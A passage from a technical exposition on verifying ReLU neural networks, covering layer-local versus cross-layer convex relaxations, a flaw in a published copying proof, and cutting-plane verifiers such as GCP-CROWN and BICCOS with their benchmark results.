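The first step drops three nonnegative terms, the second uses p₄ ≥ 0.5 − u₂, and the third uses the chord u₂ ≤ (x + 1)/2. The result, y ≥ −x, relates the output directly to the input, but it follows from adding inequalities that each come from a single layer, so every assignment that satisfies those inequalities also satisfies it. For example, P₁'s worst assignment, which has x = 0 and y = 0, satisfies it.

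Other lower lines for the p neurons give other inequalities, but for the same reason, none of them can prove a lower bound on y above 0.

Solving one linear program over all layers at once has the same limit. By linear programming duality, if the program has a finite minimum, some combination of its constraints proves exactly that minimum. The solver in effect finds this combination, which back-substitution may miss, but here it proves only y ≥ 0.

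Back-substitution is still worth doing, because it preserves relations that intervals discard. Take u₁ − u₂ in the running example. The separate ranges [0, 2] and [0, 1] put the difference anywhere in [−1, 2]. Substituting u₁ = x + 1 and the chord for u₂ gives

u₁ − u₂ ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2 ≥ 0,

and substituting u₂ ≥ x gives u₁ − u₂ ≤ 1. The resulting range, [0, 1], is exact.

Back-substitution can tighten the final bound indirectly, because the better ranges it produces can shrink the triangles in later layers. This cannot improve the output bound in the running example, where the range of every ReLU input is already exact.

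Multi-neuron constraints within one layer, by contrast, can remove assignments that the single-neuron triangles allow. One example is p₁ ≤ u₂. The input of p₃ in the second ReLU step is u₂ − 0.5, so this inequality relates one neuron's output to another neuron's input in the same step. The separate triangles do not imply it, since at x = 0 they allow u₂ = 0 together with p₁ = 0.5.

P₁'s lower bound on y stays at 0 even though P₁ covers all four p neurons together, because treating more neurons jointly does not lengthen the window. The constraint p₁ ≥ u₂ gives the exact answer, though it involves only one neuron from each ReLU step.

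### Relaxing an affine map and its ReLU together

The shortest cross-layer constraint involving a ReLU step covers two layers, such as an affine map and the ReLU step that follows it. The relaxation by Tjandraatmadja and Anderson is an example because it handles one ReLU together with all the inputs of its affine map.

The network for the maximum of two inputs in [0, 1] shows what the longer window adds to the triangle. Its output is x₂ + c, where c = ReLU(a) and a = x₁ − x₂. The triangle's upper bound on this output is 1.5, because its chord allows c = 0.5 when x₁ = x₂ = 1.

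Now examine the affine map and the ReLU together. Over the square of inputs, c equals 1 at the corner (1, 0) and 0 at the other three corners. Because ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is a convex function, the largest values of c that averaging can produce come from the corners. The upper faces of the convex hull are

c ≤ x₁ and c ≤ 1 − x₂.

Adding x₂ to both sides of the second inequality gives x₂ + c ≤ 1, which is exact.

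The triangle allowed c = 0.5 at (1, 1) because a = 0 is the average of a = 1 and a = −1, where c is 1 and 0. But only the input (1, 0) produces a = 1, and only (0, 1) produces a = −1. Those inputs average to (0.5, 0.5), not (1, 1). The triangle drops this connection between a and the inputs, which the joint window keeps.

This drop from 1.5 to 1 improves on the triangle relaxation, but not necessarily on P₁. Mao and colleagues get the exact bound without a cross-layer constraint by carrying x₂ through a stable neuron. Their relaxation, M₁, takes the convex hull of all the inputs to a ReLU step together with the output of one of its neurons. If b is the carried copy of x₂, the affine map from (x₁, x₂) to (a, b) is invertible, so the window can start after that map without losing precision, and M₁ gives the same two inequalities as the joint window.

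The network's architecture can change this result. Suppose x₂ reaches the output through a skip connection, which carries a value around a layer instead of through it. The ReLU step then receives only a, so the best constraint from that step alone is the chord, and the bound returns to 1.5. A window that also includes the affine map still gives 1, so in this network, treating the layers jointly gives a strictly tighter bound than any method that treats them one at a time.

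In a plain chain of layers without skip connections, joining an affine map to the ReLU step after it does not change the set of values passed forward. For any convex starting set S, the joint window and P₁ allow the same set of ReLU outputs, namely all averages of the outputs that exact runs from S produce. The joint window can place tighter limits on which values before the affine map can occur with those outputs, as it does in the max example. But later layers receive only the ReLU outputs, so these limits do not tighten the final bound.

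In the running example, each ReLU's affine map has only one input: x for u₁ and u₂, u₁ for p₁ and p₂, and u₂ for p₃ and p₄. Relaxing one ReLU together with all of its affine map's inputs therefore gives the ordinary triangle again. No such constraint can include both p₁ and u₂, and the lower bound on y stays at 0.

### Copying the input into every layer

A copy of x in the hidden layer did not help P₁ in the running example. But in the February 2026 version of their paper, Mao and colleagues copied the input into every hidden layer to prove that, for every network f and every convex polytope X of inputs, there is a network g such that g equals f on X and P₁ bounds g's output exactly.

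The proof constructs g by adding neurons to every hidden layer of f, one to carry a copy of each input coordinate. If a value t never falls below m, then ReLU(t − m) + m = t, so a ReLU can pass the value on unchanged. In the proof sketch on their conference poster, Mao and colleagues give the copies zero weight in the last layer, so adding them does not affect the output.

The last hidden layer contains x, and P₁ takes the convex hull of the last layer's graph, so P₁ supposedly obtains the convex hull of all pairs (x, g(x)). Taking a convex hull does not change the smallest or largest output, so the output bounds would then be exact.

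A later revision of the paper drops the copies and proves the theorem with a construction based on clipping. It doesn't explain the change, but a short calculation on the running example shows that the copying argument fails.

The smallest input is −1, so the first hidden layer can copy x with a neuron q = ReLU(x + 1), and the second can pass the copy on with r = ReLU(q). The neuron q duplicates u₁, and r is redundant too, since p₁ − p₂ already equals x. Adding both anyway, to follow the construction exactly, gives these steps:

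1. The inputs −1 and 1 produce (u₁, u₂, q) = (0, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 2). P₁ must allow their average, (1, 0.5, 1).
2. An exact run of the second affine map and ReLU step from that average gives p₁ = p₂ = p₃ = p₄ = 0 and r = 1.
3. The last layer gives r zero weight, so y = 0.

P₁'s lower bound is still 0, and the true minimum is still 1.

The argument wrongly infers from "the last hidden layer contains x" that P₁ obtains the convex hull of all pairs (x, g(x)). At that layer, P₁ allows the vector (p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄, r) = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), where r = 1 corresponds to x = 0. A real run from x = 0 has p₄ = 0.5, so this vector combines a correct copy of the input with p values that the input does not produce. P₁ takes the hull of the last layer's graph over all vectors that the earlier constraints allow, including this one. For the argument to work, those constraints would have to allow only averages of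 vectors from real runs.

The lemma that limits P₁ at any cut applies to every network, including g, and leads to the same conclusion. Cutting g after its first ReLU step shows that P₁'s lower bound is at most 0, because the hull at that cut contains (1, 0.5, 1). The same version of the paper contains both the lemma and the copying argument, which contradict each other on g.

The poster's sketch is shorter and more ambiguous. It relies on a multi-neuron relaxation that captures the convex hull of the last layer. If this means the hull of the last layer's values on real runs, a verifier has to examine the whole network jointly to derive it, and a window that large gives exact output bounds with or without copies. If it means the hull that P₁ computes from the constraints passed forward, the calculation above is a counterexample.

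Copying works when a network has only one ReLU step. P₁ then allows only averages of vectors that the network can produce at the last hidden layer, so the disputed step is correct. But P₁ is already exact for such networks, so the copies are unnecessary. With a second ReLU step, the copies let a layer-local constraint include x in a later layer, but the constraint's window still starts after the first ReLU step has bent the reachable set.

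The failure of this proof does not make the theorem false. The theorem asks only for some network that computes the same function on X, and for the running example there is a simple one:

y = 1 + 2ReLU(−x) + 4ReLU(x − 0.5).

On [−1, 1], this network gives the same outputs as the original. The output falls from 3 to 1, stays at 1 between x = 0 and x = 0.5, and rises back to 3. The network has one ReLU step, so P₁ returns exactly [1, 3]. It avoids the looser bounds by replacing the original hidden layers, whereas the copying construction keeps those layers, and P₁ still allows unreachable points in them.

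## How many layers a constraint must span

A window of three layers recovers the exact range of the running example, but windows that cover any fixed fraction of the depth short of the whole will fail on some network. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove this in later versions of *Multi-Neuron Unleashes Expressivity of ReLU Networks Under Convex Relaxation*. An earlier version, under a different title, claimed that one layer was enough for every network. Its proof relied on a lemma stating that ReLU networks turn every convex polytope into another convex polytope. The running example contradicts this lemma, because its first ReLU step turns a straight segment into a bent path.

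### Windows of r layers

The input is v₀, the values after layer i are vᵢ, and the output of a network with L layers is v_L. P_r goes through the windows of r layers in order, from the one that starts at v₀ to the one that ends at v_L. For the window that starts at vᵢ, S is the set of values of vᵢ that satisfy every constraint derived so far, or the whole input region if i = 0. P_r keeps the constraints that describe the convex hull of all exact runs from vᵢ to vᵢ₊ᵣ that start in S.

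The linear program then minimises the output subject to the constraints from all the windows. With r = 1 this is P₁.

In the running example, v₁ is the pair (x + 1, x), v₂ is (u₁, u₂), v₃ holds the inputs of the four p neurons, v₄ holds their outputs, and v₅ is y. P₁ reached its bound of 0 at an assignment with x = 0 and (u₁, u₂) = (1, 0.5), and with zeros in v₃, v₄ and v₅. P₂ has four windows, and this assignment satisfies the constraints from all of them:

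- **Windows starting at v₀ and v₁.** As far as v₃, the assignment is the average of the real runs from x = −1 and x = 1. The inputs of the p neurons are (−1, 1, −0.5, 0.5) on one run and (1, −1, 0.5, −0.5) on the other, so they average to zero. A convex hull always contains such averages.
- **Windows starting at v₂ and v₃.** From v₂ onwards, the assignment is an exact run from a pair that the earlier constraints allow. The hull contains every such run.

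P₂ therefore returns a lower bound of 0, just as P₁ does.

P₃ has a window from v₁ to v₄, the same one that proves p₁ ≥ u₂. That window contains only real runs, on which the four p values sum to between 0.5 and 1.5. The last layer doubles the sum, so P₃ returns exactly [1, 3].

P₂ allows the bad assignment because the assignment is an average of real runs up to v₃ and an exact run from v₂ onwards. A window can exclude it only by starting before v₂ and ending after v₃, so it must span at least three layers. A longer overlap between the two ranges would require a longer window.

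### Ten layers that do nothing

We now insert ten layers just after (u₁, u₂), consisting of five affine maps that leave the pair unchanged, each followed by a ReLU step. Both u₁ and u₂ are nonnegative on real runs and everywhere in the triangle that P₁ allows, so the ReLU steps don't change the pair either. The network computes the same function but now has 15 layers. The inputs of the p neurons are now v₁₃, their outputs are v₁₄, and y is v₁₅.

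If every copy of the pair has the value (1, 0.5), the assignment is an average of real runs up to v₁₃ and an exact run from v₂ onwards. A window can exclude it only by starting no later than v₁ and ending no earlier than v₁₄, so it must span at least 13 layers. Every relaxation from P₁ to P₁₂ returns a lower bound of 0, and P₁₃ returns 1.

Each added layer makes both the network and the required window one layer longer:

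| Layers inserted | Depth | Longest window that still gives 0 | Share of the depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| 10 | 15 | 12 | 80% |
| 100 | 105 | 102 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 1,005 | 1,002 | 99.7% |

Mao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Take any ReLU network that consists of a first part f₁ and a second part f₂, and any fraction α below 1. Their lemma says that some longer network, with L layers, computes the same function on the input region X and satisfies

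lower bound from windows of ⌊αL⌋ layers ≤ the minimum of f₂ over the convex hull of f₁(X).

Here ⌊αL⌋ means αL rounded down, and the window always has at least one layer. The right-hand side is the same limit that applied to P₁ when the network was cut between f₁ and f₂. Therefore, on a suitably lengthened network, a relaxation that jointly covers 99% of the layers can do no better than that limit.

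The proof inserts enough identity layers that no window contains values from both before and after the block. If f₁ has L₁ layers and f₂ has L₂, a total depth of at least both (L₁ + L₂ + 1)/(1 − α) and 1/α is enough. For the running example with α = 0.9, this gives 60 layers, 55 of them identities. But counting directly as above shows that 21 layers are enough, because 90% of 21 rounds down to 18 and the required window has 19.

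The relaxation can still handle each part of the network well. In the 15-layer network, P₁₂ has a window that covers everything from the first copy of (u₁, u₂) to y, but its lower bound is 0 because the set S at the start of that window is the whole triangle.

The theorem on cross-layer relaxations follows from the lemma and the rescaling used for P₁. For every convex polytope of inputs with more than one point, every α below 1 and every T > 0, there is a network whose true minimum exceeds the lower bound from windows of ⌊αL⌋ layers by at least T. Another network has an error of at least T in its upper bound. In the running example, replacing the output weight 2 with 2T is enough to produce this error. Windows of any fixed length also fail, because one can always insert more layers than they cover.

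Relative error can also be arbitrarily large. For the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)), whose output is always 0, P₁ returned [0, 0.5]. If enough identity layers are added after the network's first ReLU step, windows spanning any fixed fraction of the layers below 1 can't improve on that interval either.

Once a fraction of the layers is chosen, one can build a network for which constraints spanning that fraction are not enough. No single network is a counterexample for every fraction; the 15-layer example, for instance, stops being one when constraints span 13 layers.

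### Sigmoid and tanh

ReLU networks can copy nonnegative values exactly, but sigmoid and tanh networks can generally only approximate a copy because their activation functions are curved. The conference version of the paper inserted approximate copies and claimed the cross-layer theorem for every non-polynomial activation.

Small errors in the copies may allow windows that cover only part of the chain to exclude the bad assignment. If a layer is even slightly curved, its output at the average of two inputs usually differs from the average of its outputs at those inputs. The bad assignment then can't be both an average of real runs and an exact run along the whole chain.

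The current version of the paper replaces the copies with a chain of layers that preserves one midpoint exactly. Suppose a layer can reach the values s₁ and s₂ but not their midpoint z. For tanh, the chain works as follows:

1. An invertible affine map sends s₁ to a vector whose entries are all −1, s₂ to one whose entries are all 1, and z to the zero vector.
2. Tanh turns these entries into about −0.76, 0.76 and 0. The third value is still the midpoint of the other two.
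3. Another affine map divides by 0.76, which restores −1, 1 and 0, and steps 2 and 3 repeat as often as needed.

Other values change. For example, an entry of 0.5 becomes about 0.61 after one round. But the image of z remains the midpoint of the images of s₁ and s₂ at every layer, so the overlap can be arbitrarily long. Every layer in the chain is also one-to-one, so no reachable value equals the image of z. A final subnetwork approximates a multiple of the squared distance to that image. Its output is at most T/2 at the image of z and at least 3T/2 at every reachable value, so the error is at least T.

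This argument applies only to continuous, non-polynomial activations that are one-to-one and map the midpoint of some pair of inputs to the midpoint of their outputs. Mao and colleagues call such activations admissible and check the conditions for sigmoid, tanh, arctangent and softsign. Softplus, log(1 + eᵗ), fails because it is strictly convex, so its value at the midpoint of two inputs is always below the average of their outputs. GELU, a common activation in language models, fails because it isn't one-to-one. The current proof of the cross-layer theorem therefore doesn't cover softplus or GELU, although the layer-by-layer theorem does.

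### What the "universal convex barrier" rules out

P_L is a convex relaxation whose output bounds are exact, because its single window covers the whole network and its constraints describe the convex hull of all complete runs. The conclusion on Mao and colleagues' conference poster, that convex relaxations can't be complete verifiers "even with arbitrary computational resources", is therefore false if taken literally. Mao and colleagues acknowledge this in their paper and describe a hard threshold, with windows of ⌊αL⌋ layers complete at α = 1 and incomplete at every smaller α.

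A network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ combinations of regimes, and it is affine on the inputs that belong to each one. P_L is therefore the hull of finitely many bounded polytopes, so it also needs only finitely many inequalities, and a verifier could in principle list them all.

Counting layers gives a sharper threshold than the fraction does. In a network that alternates affine maps and ReLU steps, with an affine map at each end, a window of L − 2 layers always gives exact bounds. It can start after the first affine map, where the allowed values still form a convex set of reachable points, and end at the last ReLU step, after which only an affine map remains. The running example and its lengthened versions show that, for every odd depth from five upwards, a window of L − 3 layers can fail to give exact bounds. So, in the worst case, a window must contain every ReLU step in the network.

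The paper's discussion section states the barrier more carefully: any relaxation fixed in advance, with arbitrarily large but finite resources, fails on some network. This version doesn't apply to P_L, because its window grows with the network. But a limit fixed in advance is a problem for other methods too. A branch-and-bound verifier that must stop after a million cases, for example, isn't complete either. The theorem about fractions is more informative, because it shows that failures occur even when the window grows with the network. The theorem doesn't apply to verifiers that draw some of their constraints from the network as a whole.

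The lower bound from P_L is the true minimum, so computing it in polynomial time would settle robustness in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P = NP. Having many inequalities doesn't by itself make a relaxation hard to solve. The single-ReLU relaxation by Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues can also need exponentially many, but an algorithm can quickly find a violated one. If an equally quick search existed for P_L, standard results in linear programming would give a quick way to find the exact minimum.

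Computing P₁'s bounds is also intractable in the worst case, because P₁ is exact for networks with one ReLU step, and Froese and colleagues showed that exact verification is coNP-hard for such networks. Shortening a verifier's windows from L layers to one therefore gives up exactness without guaranteeing a fast calculation. To be fast, practical methods must also limit how many neurons they treat jointly or keep only some of the valid inequalities.

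The poster also says that the barrier discourages trading computational efficiency for more precision than current methods achieve. This doesn't follow from the theorem. A verifier usually needs to prove one property of one network, and an inexact bound can be enough for that. For example, P₃ is enough to prove that the output of the five-layer running example always exceeds 0.5, but P₂ is not. Whether the extra computation is worth it depends on the network and on what else the verifier could do with the time.

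### Deleting the extra layers

Anyone verifying the lengthened example would simplify it first. In this particular network, all the inserted ReLUs are stable, so a preprocessing step could replace them with linear equations and merge the ten layers into the affine map that follows. This would restore the five-layer network, on which P₃ is exact.

The inserted layers don't have to be identities, however. Let d = u₁/2 − u₂. On real runs d equals (1 − |x|)/2, and at the unreachable pair (1, 0.5) it is 0. Let the inserted layers carry u₁ and d, and let the five ReLU steps cap d at 0.45, 0.4, 0.35, 0.3 and 0.25 in turn. Each cap takes one neuron, since

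min(d, c) = c − ReLU(c − d).

The affine map after the block recovers the second coordinate as u₁/2 − d, and the rest of the network stays as it was.

All five capping neurons are unstable, so merging stable layers removes none of the ReLU steps. The runs from x = −1 and x = 1 have d = 0, as does the bad assignment, and the caps do not change that value. The assignment is therefore still both an average and an exact run throughout the block, and P₁₂ still returns 0. The true minimum is now 0.5, at x = 0, where the caps reduce d from 0.5 to 0.25.

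A better simplifier might detect that five successive caps are equivalent to the last one. But no simplifier can find every redundancy in polynomial time unless P = NP, because detecting one can be a verification problem. For example, a block might add ReLU(g) to a value, where g is the output of another small network. The block leaves the value unchanged exactly when g is never positive, and deciding that is coNP-hard by the graph encoding of Froese and colleagues. In tanh networks, the midpoint-preserving chain isn't redundant, since deleting it would change the function.

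Short windows fail even without inserted layers. P₂ loses precision on the original running example, which has no such layers to delete. The inserted layers are needed only to show that the same failure can occur with windows covering almost the whole network.

### Networks that training produces

A harder objection to answer is that a worst-case theorem implies little about ordinary networks. Like the theorem about P₁, this one guarantees only that at least one bad network exists for each fraction. It doesn't show how often training produces such a network or how large the error would be on one that people use.

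The best reply is that completeness is itself a worst-case property. A verifier that must return exact bounds for any network a user supplies can't rely only on windows covering 90% of the depth, however well they perform on a benchmark. It also needs another method, such as splitting the problem into cases. This reply defends the theorem as a statement about guarantees, but not as a prediction about typical networks.

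Experiments show that relaxations can be loose on trained networks. Salman and colleagues found a substantial gap when they compared relaxed bounds with attacks and exact solvers. But their relaxations treated each ReLU alone and are weaker than P₁, so the gap could come from ignoring relations within a layer, across layers, or both. Separating these causes would require computing, or at least closely approximating, the bounds from P₁ and from longer windows on the same trained networks.

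## Verifiers that add constraints across layers

Working verifiers that use constraints across layers derive them from an exact description of the network instead of computing convex hulls over long windows. In this description, each unstable ReLU has a variable that must be 0 or 1. The inequality p₁ ≥ u₂, which repaired the running example, follows from it in a few lines.

### A variable for each neuron's state

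Take an unstable ReLU with input t in [l, u] and output s. Let z be 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive, and require

s ≥ 0,  s ≥ t,  s ≤ uz,  s ≤ t − l(1 − z).

If z = 1, the last inequality becomes s ≤ t, so s = t and t cannot be negative. If z = 0, the third becomes s ≤ 0, so s = 0 and t cannot be positive. At t = 0, either value of z works. These inequalities describe the ReLU exactly as long as z is a whole number. Together with the affine equations, they turn verification into a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers.

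Such programs are hard to solve exactly, so a verifier may let z take any value between 0 and 1. This gives an ordinary linear program, but not a tighter one. Write z₀ for the state of u₂ in the running example. Its upper inequalities are

u₂ ≤ z₀ and u₂ ≤ x + 1 − z₀,

and adding them gives 2u₂ ≤ x + 1, the chord of the usual triangle. The lower bound on y is still 0.

The new variable helps once the verifier uses the fact that z₀ is a whole number. Since p₁ is at least 0 and at least u₁ − 1 = x, the two inequalities above give

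p₁ − u₂ ≥ −z₀ and p₁ − u₂ ≥ x − (x + 1 − z₀) = z₀ − 1.

The first of these gives p₁ ≥ u₂ when z₀ = 0, and the second gives it when z₀ = 1, so p₁ ≥ u₂ holds on every real run. At z₀ = 0.5, the two inequalities only give p₁ − u₂ ≥ −0.5, and P₁'s worst assignment, with p₁ = 0 and u₂ = 0.5, reaches that limit.

This derivation uses only single-layer inequalities, but it proves a cross-layer constraint because it checks z₀ = 0 and z₀ = 1 separately. This keeps the two segments of the bent path apart until the second ReLU step, whereas P₁ merges them into a triangle before that step.

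Mixed-integer solvers automate steps like this one by searching for cuts, which here are inequalities that every whole-number solution satisfies and some fractional solutions violate. Mixed-integer rounding, a standard way of finding cuts, produces p₁ ≥ u₂ from the two inequalities above.

### Adding cuts to bound propagation

A solver's cut can combine values from anywhere in the network. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, write the general form as a sum over the ReLU steps:

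Σᵢ (hᵢ·tᵢ + gᵢ·sᵢ + qᵢ·zᵢ) ≤ d.

Here tᵢ, sᵢ and zᵢ are the inputs, outputs and states of the neurons in the i-th ReLU step, and hᵢ, gᵢ and qᵢ are vectors of coefficients. The cut p₁ ≥ u₂, rewritten as u₂ − p₁ ≤ 0, has a coefficient of 1 on u₂ in the first step, −1 on p₁ in the second, and 0 on everything else.

The fastest verifiers of the time computed bounds by back-substitution on a graphics processor (GPU), which is much faster than solving a linear program, but they could not use cuts that join distant layers. GCP-CROWN, the method in Zhang and colleagues' paper, extends back-substitution to include these cuts. It is part of α,β-CROWN, and without cuts it reduces to β-CROWN, that tool's earlier branch-and-bound method.

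The extension gives each cut a multiplier β ≥ 0. On any run that satisfies u₂ − p₁ ≤ 0,

y ≥ y + β(u₂ − p₁),

because the added term is never positive. The verifier can therefore bound the right-hand side with layer-local inequalities, and the result is still a lower bound on y. With β = 2 the p₁ terms cancel:

y + 2(u₂ − p₁) = 2(p₂ + p₃ + p₄) + 2u₂ ≥ 2(0.5 − u₂) + 2u₂ = 1.

This is the true minimum. Other multipliers give valid but weaker bounds. With β = 0, the cut has no effect and the bound is 0. With β = 1, the bound is 0.5. With β = 3, it falls back to 0.5 because the coefficient of p₁ becomes negative and the verifier has to use the chord of p₁.

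In a larger network, the procedure works backwards from the output and keeps a coefficient for every value it reaches. At each layer that appears in a cut, it adds β times the cut's coefficients for that layer. In the example, it changes the coefficient of p₁ from 2 to 2 − β, and one ReLU step earlier it adds β to the coefficient of u₂. Because both changes use the same β, the cut connects the two layers even though the procedure handles them one after the other.

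Back-substitution normally weights the inequalities s ≤ uz and s ≤ t − l(1 − z) so that z cancels, which gives the chord. If a cut also contains z, cancelling it requires different weights, and Zhang and colleagues derive a formula for suitable ones. The verifier then improves all the multipliers by gradient ascent. It can stop at any time because every nonnegative choice of multipliers gives a valid bound.

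### Where the cuts come from

Zhang and colleagues get the cuts from CPLEX, a commercial mixed-integer solver. They chose it after an experiment on oval21, a benchmark of 30 robustness properties from the 2021 verification competition. A mixed-integer solver given tight bounds on each neuron's input proved 15 of the properties, four more than any competition entry. It explored far fewer branches than the specialised tools, often because its cuts had brought it close to a proof before it started branching.

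GCP-CROWN uses cplex to generate cuts, but not to branch. One copy of cplex runs on CPUs for each rival label, while the GPU carries out branch-and-bound without waiting for new cuts. After each round, the verifier collects any that are ready. These cuts hold in every subproblem because cplex derives them for the original problem, before any split.

Cuts become available gradually, so Zhang and colleagues also changed the order of the search. The verifier works first on the subproblems closest to being proved and leaves the difficult ones until it has stronger cuts.

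The first results were striking. On oval20, an older benchmark with three small CIFAR-10 image classifiers, GCP-CROWN proved every property. On one network the average time fell from 118 seconds with β-CROWN to 4 seconds, and the average number of branches from about 208,000 to about 2,600. On oval21, the number of proved properties rose from 11 to 23, out of at most 27 that could be true. (The text of the paper gives 22, but 23 fits the reported timeouts.)

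Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) provide a fairer comparison in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, for which they reran β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN. Seven of their networks are small image classifiers, most trained to resist attacks, with 200 test images each. On the six CIFAR networks, GCP-CROWN's cplex cuts raised certified accuracy by 1.5 to 5 percentage points. On the MNIST network, certified accuracy fell from 71.0% to 70.5%, and the average time per image doubled.

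The cuts did not help on large networks. On two benchmarks whose networks have between 14.4 and 31.6 million parameters, GCP-CROWN proved 119 and 134 properties, against 119 and 135 for β-CROWN, and took longer on average. The mixed-integer program grows with the network, and CPLEX may not find any cuts before time runs out.

These comparisons measure the combined effect of all of cplex's cuts. They do not show how much of the gain comes from cross-layer constraints, because the solver can also find cuts that involve several neurons in one ReLU step. Counting the layers in each cut would not separate the two kinds, because a cut that involves two ReLU steps may still follow from single-layer constraints. A direct test would remove the cuts that single-layer constraints already imply and run the verifier again.

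Zhang and colleagues compare GCP-CROWN with MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier whose multi-neuron constraints each stay within one layer. GCP-CROWN proves more, but this is weak evidence for cross-layer cuts. In Zhou and colleagues' table, MN-BaB also proves less than β-CROWN on all four networks where both ran, although β-CROWN has no multi-neuron constraints and had a shorter time limit. Other differences between the tools evidently matter more than the multi-neuron constraints.

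### Cuts from proved subproblems

Zhou and colleagues' own method, BICCOS, takes its cuts from the branch-and-bound search and needs no mixed-integer solver. Each subproblem fixes some neurons as active and others as inactive. If the verifier proves the property for a subproblem, no counterexample can have that combination of states, and BICCOS writes an inequality that rules it out.

Let A be the set of neurons that the subproblem fixes as active and I the set that it fixes as inactive. The cut is

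(sum of z over A) − (sum of z over I) ≤ |A| − 1,

where |A| is the number of neurons in A. Among whole-number assignments, only the proved combination violates it. If the proved subproblem had neurons 1 and 3 inactive, for example, the cut is z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1, so at least one of the two must be active.

On its own, this cut does not help the search that produced it, because every other open subproblem is on the opposite side of at least one split along the proved path and so already satisfies the cut. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the cut by removing some of the splits and checking whether the proof still works.

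The running example shows why this matters. Suppose the verifier has to prove that y is at least 0.5 and splits first on p₃, whose state we call z₃.

1. At the unreachable pair (1, 0.5), the input of p₃ is exactly 0, so both halves of the split contain that pair. The lower bound on y is still 0 in each half.
2. The verifier takes the half where p₃ is inactive and splits it on u₂. If u₂ is inactive, then u₂ = 0, p₄ is at least 0.5 and y is at least 1. This subproblem is proved.
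3. The resulting cut is z₀ + z₃ ≥ 1. In the other half p₃ is active, so z₃ = 1 and the cut adds nothing.
4. BICCOS cancels the split on p₃ and computes the bound again. With u₂ inactive, y is still at least 1, so the cut becomes z₀ ≥ 1.
5. In the half where p₃ is active, z₀ ≥ 1 forces u₂ = x. Since u₂ is at least 0.5 there, so are x and p₁, and y is at least 1. The shortened cut has proved this half without another split.

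The only case left has p₃ inactive and u₂ active, and layer-local constraints are enough to prove y ≥ 1 there.

Every real run satisfies p₁ ≥ u₂, but runs with x below 0 have u₂ inactive and violate the cut z₀ ≥ 1. BICCOS can discard those runs because it has already proved that they satisfy the property. Its cuts therefore preserve whether a counterexample exists, but not the range of the output. A verifier proving a different property of the same network could not simply reuse them.

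### How BICCOS shortens a cut

Trying every subset of the splits would take too long, so BICCOS chooses which splits to remove using information it already has. It records how much each split improved the lower bound, and it has a multiplier for each split. A positive multiplier means that the split contributes to the current proof, so BICCOS keeps it. BICCOS removes a set percentage of the other splits, starting with those that improved the bound least, and recomputes the bound. If the property still holds, it stores the shorter cut and repeats the process; otherwise, it stops.

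Some pairs of cuts can also be merged. For example, adding z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1 and z₁ − z₂ ≤ 0 gives 2z₁ ≤ 1, so z₁, which is either 0 or 1, must be 0.

The multipliers come from an extension of GCP-CROWN. The original did not account for cuts containing a z that a split had already fixed, so it could give wrong bounds. Rewriting every cut for every subproblem would take a lot of computation, so Zhou and colleagues instead add multipliers for the fixed states, which lets all subproblems share one list of cuts.

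BICCOS also explores subproblems with few splits first, because they give cuts that involve few neurons. Before the main search, it can grow several shallow trees that split on different neurons. A cut from one tree applies in all the others and may be useful there even without being shortened. After a short time limit, BICCOS keeps the tree it has expanded most often and drops the rest.

The running example shows another reason to shorten cuts. A cut from k splits requires k numbers between 0 and 1 to add up to at least 1, where each number is either a z or 1 − z. If every z is 0.5, the sum is k/2, so the cut holds whenever k is 2 or more. P₁'s worst assignment allows all five unstable neurons to have z = 0.5. Therefore, no collection of cuts on two or more states can raise the first bound above 0, but the single-neuron cut z₀ ≥ 1 raises it to 1. Longer cuts help only after splits have fixed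 some of their neurons.

### What the BICCOS experiments separate

Zhou and colleagues tested several versions of their method. The basic version uses cuts from proved subproblems and shortens them. Another adds the search over several trees. The automatic version, which is the default, selects several trees, CPLEX cuts or both for each problem. The table gives the percentage of properties that each version proved on six of the ten benchmarks. The last column gives an upper limit on this percentage, because attacks found counterexamples to the remaining properties.

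| Benchmark | β-CROWN (no cuts) | GCP-CROWN (cplex cuts) | BICCOS, basic | BICCOS, several trees | BICCOS, automatic | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 70.5 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 45.5 | 48.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 49.0 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 47.5 | 49.0 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 54.5 | 65.0 |
| oval22 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
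| cifar100-2024 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 62.5 | 84.0 |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 67.5 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 78.5 |

The basic version proves more properties than β-CROWN on every benchmark. On the two benchmarks with large networks, cifar100-2024 and tinyimagenet-2024, it proves six and five more properties out of 200, respectively, while cplex cuts add none. On oval22, whose networks are small enough for cplex, the cplex cuts do better than the basic version, but the automatic version proves the most, which suggests that the two kinds of cut partly complement each other.

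The search over several trees contributes little. Zhou and colleagues write that it significantly boosts performance and credit it with 54.5% on CIFAR CNN-B-Adv. In their table, the version with this search reaches 52.5%, half a point above the basic version. The 54.5% is the result for the automatic version, which may also use cplex cuts. Over all ten benchmarks, adding the search raises the result on two, lowers it on four and leaves it unchanged on four.

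How much time the cuts add is harder to determine from these experiments. Each attempt to shorten a cut requires another bound computation. On CIFAR CNN-B-Adv, the average time rises from 6.4 seconds with β-CROWN to 17.8 seconds with the automatic version. But the averages cover only the properties each method proved, so a method that also proves difficult ones can look slower. On the two large benchmarks, the basic version proves more properties and has a lower average time.

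None of the versions isolates the effect of cross-layer constraints. A BICCOS cut contains the neurons the search split on, which may belong to one ReLU step or several. Even a cut containing only one neuron depends on a bound for the output, so its proof involves the whole network, as P_L's constraints do. The theorem about windows covering a fixed fraction of the depth therefore does not limit BICCOS. Each subproblem's proof uses layer-local constraints, and the rest of the overall proof comes from splitting neurons into separate cases.

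### Implications between two neurons

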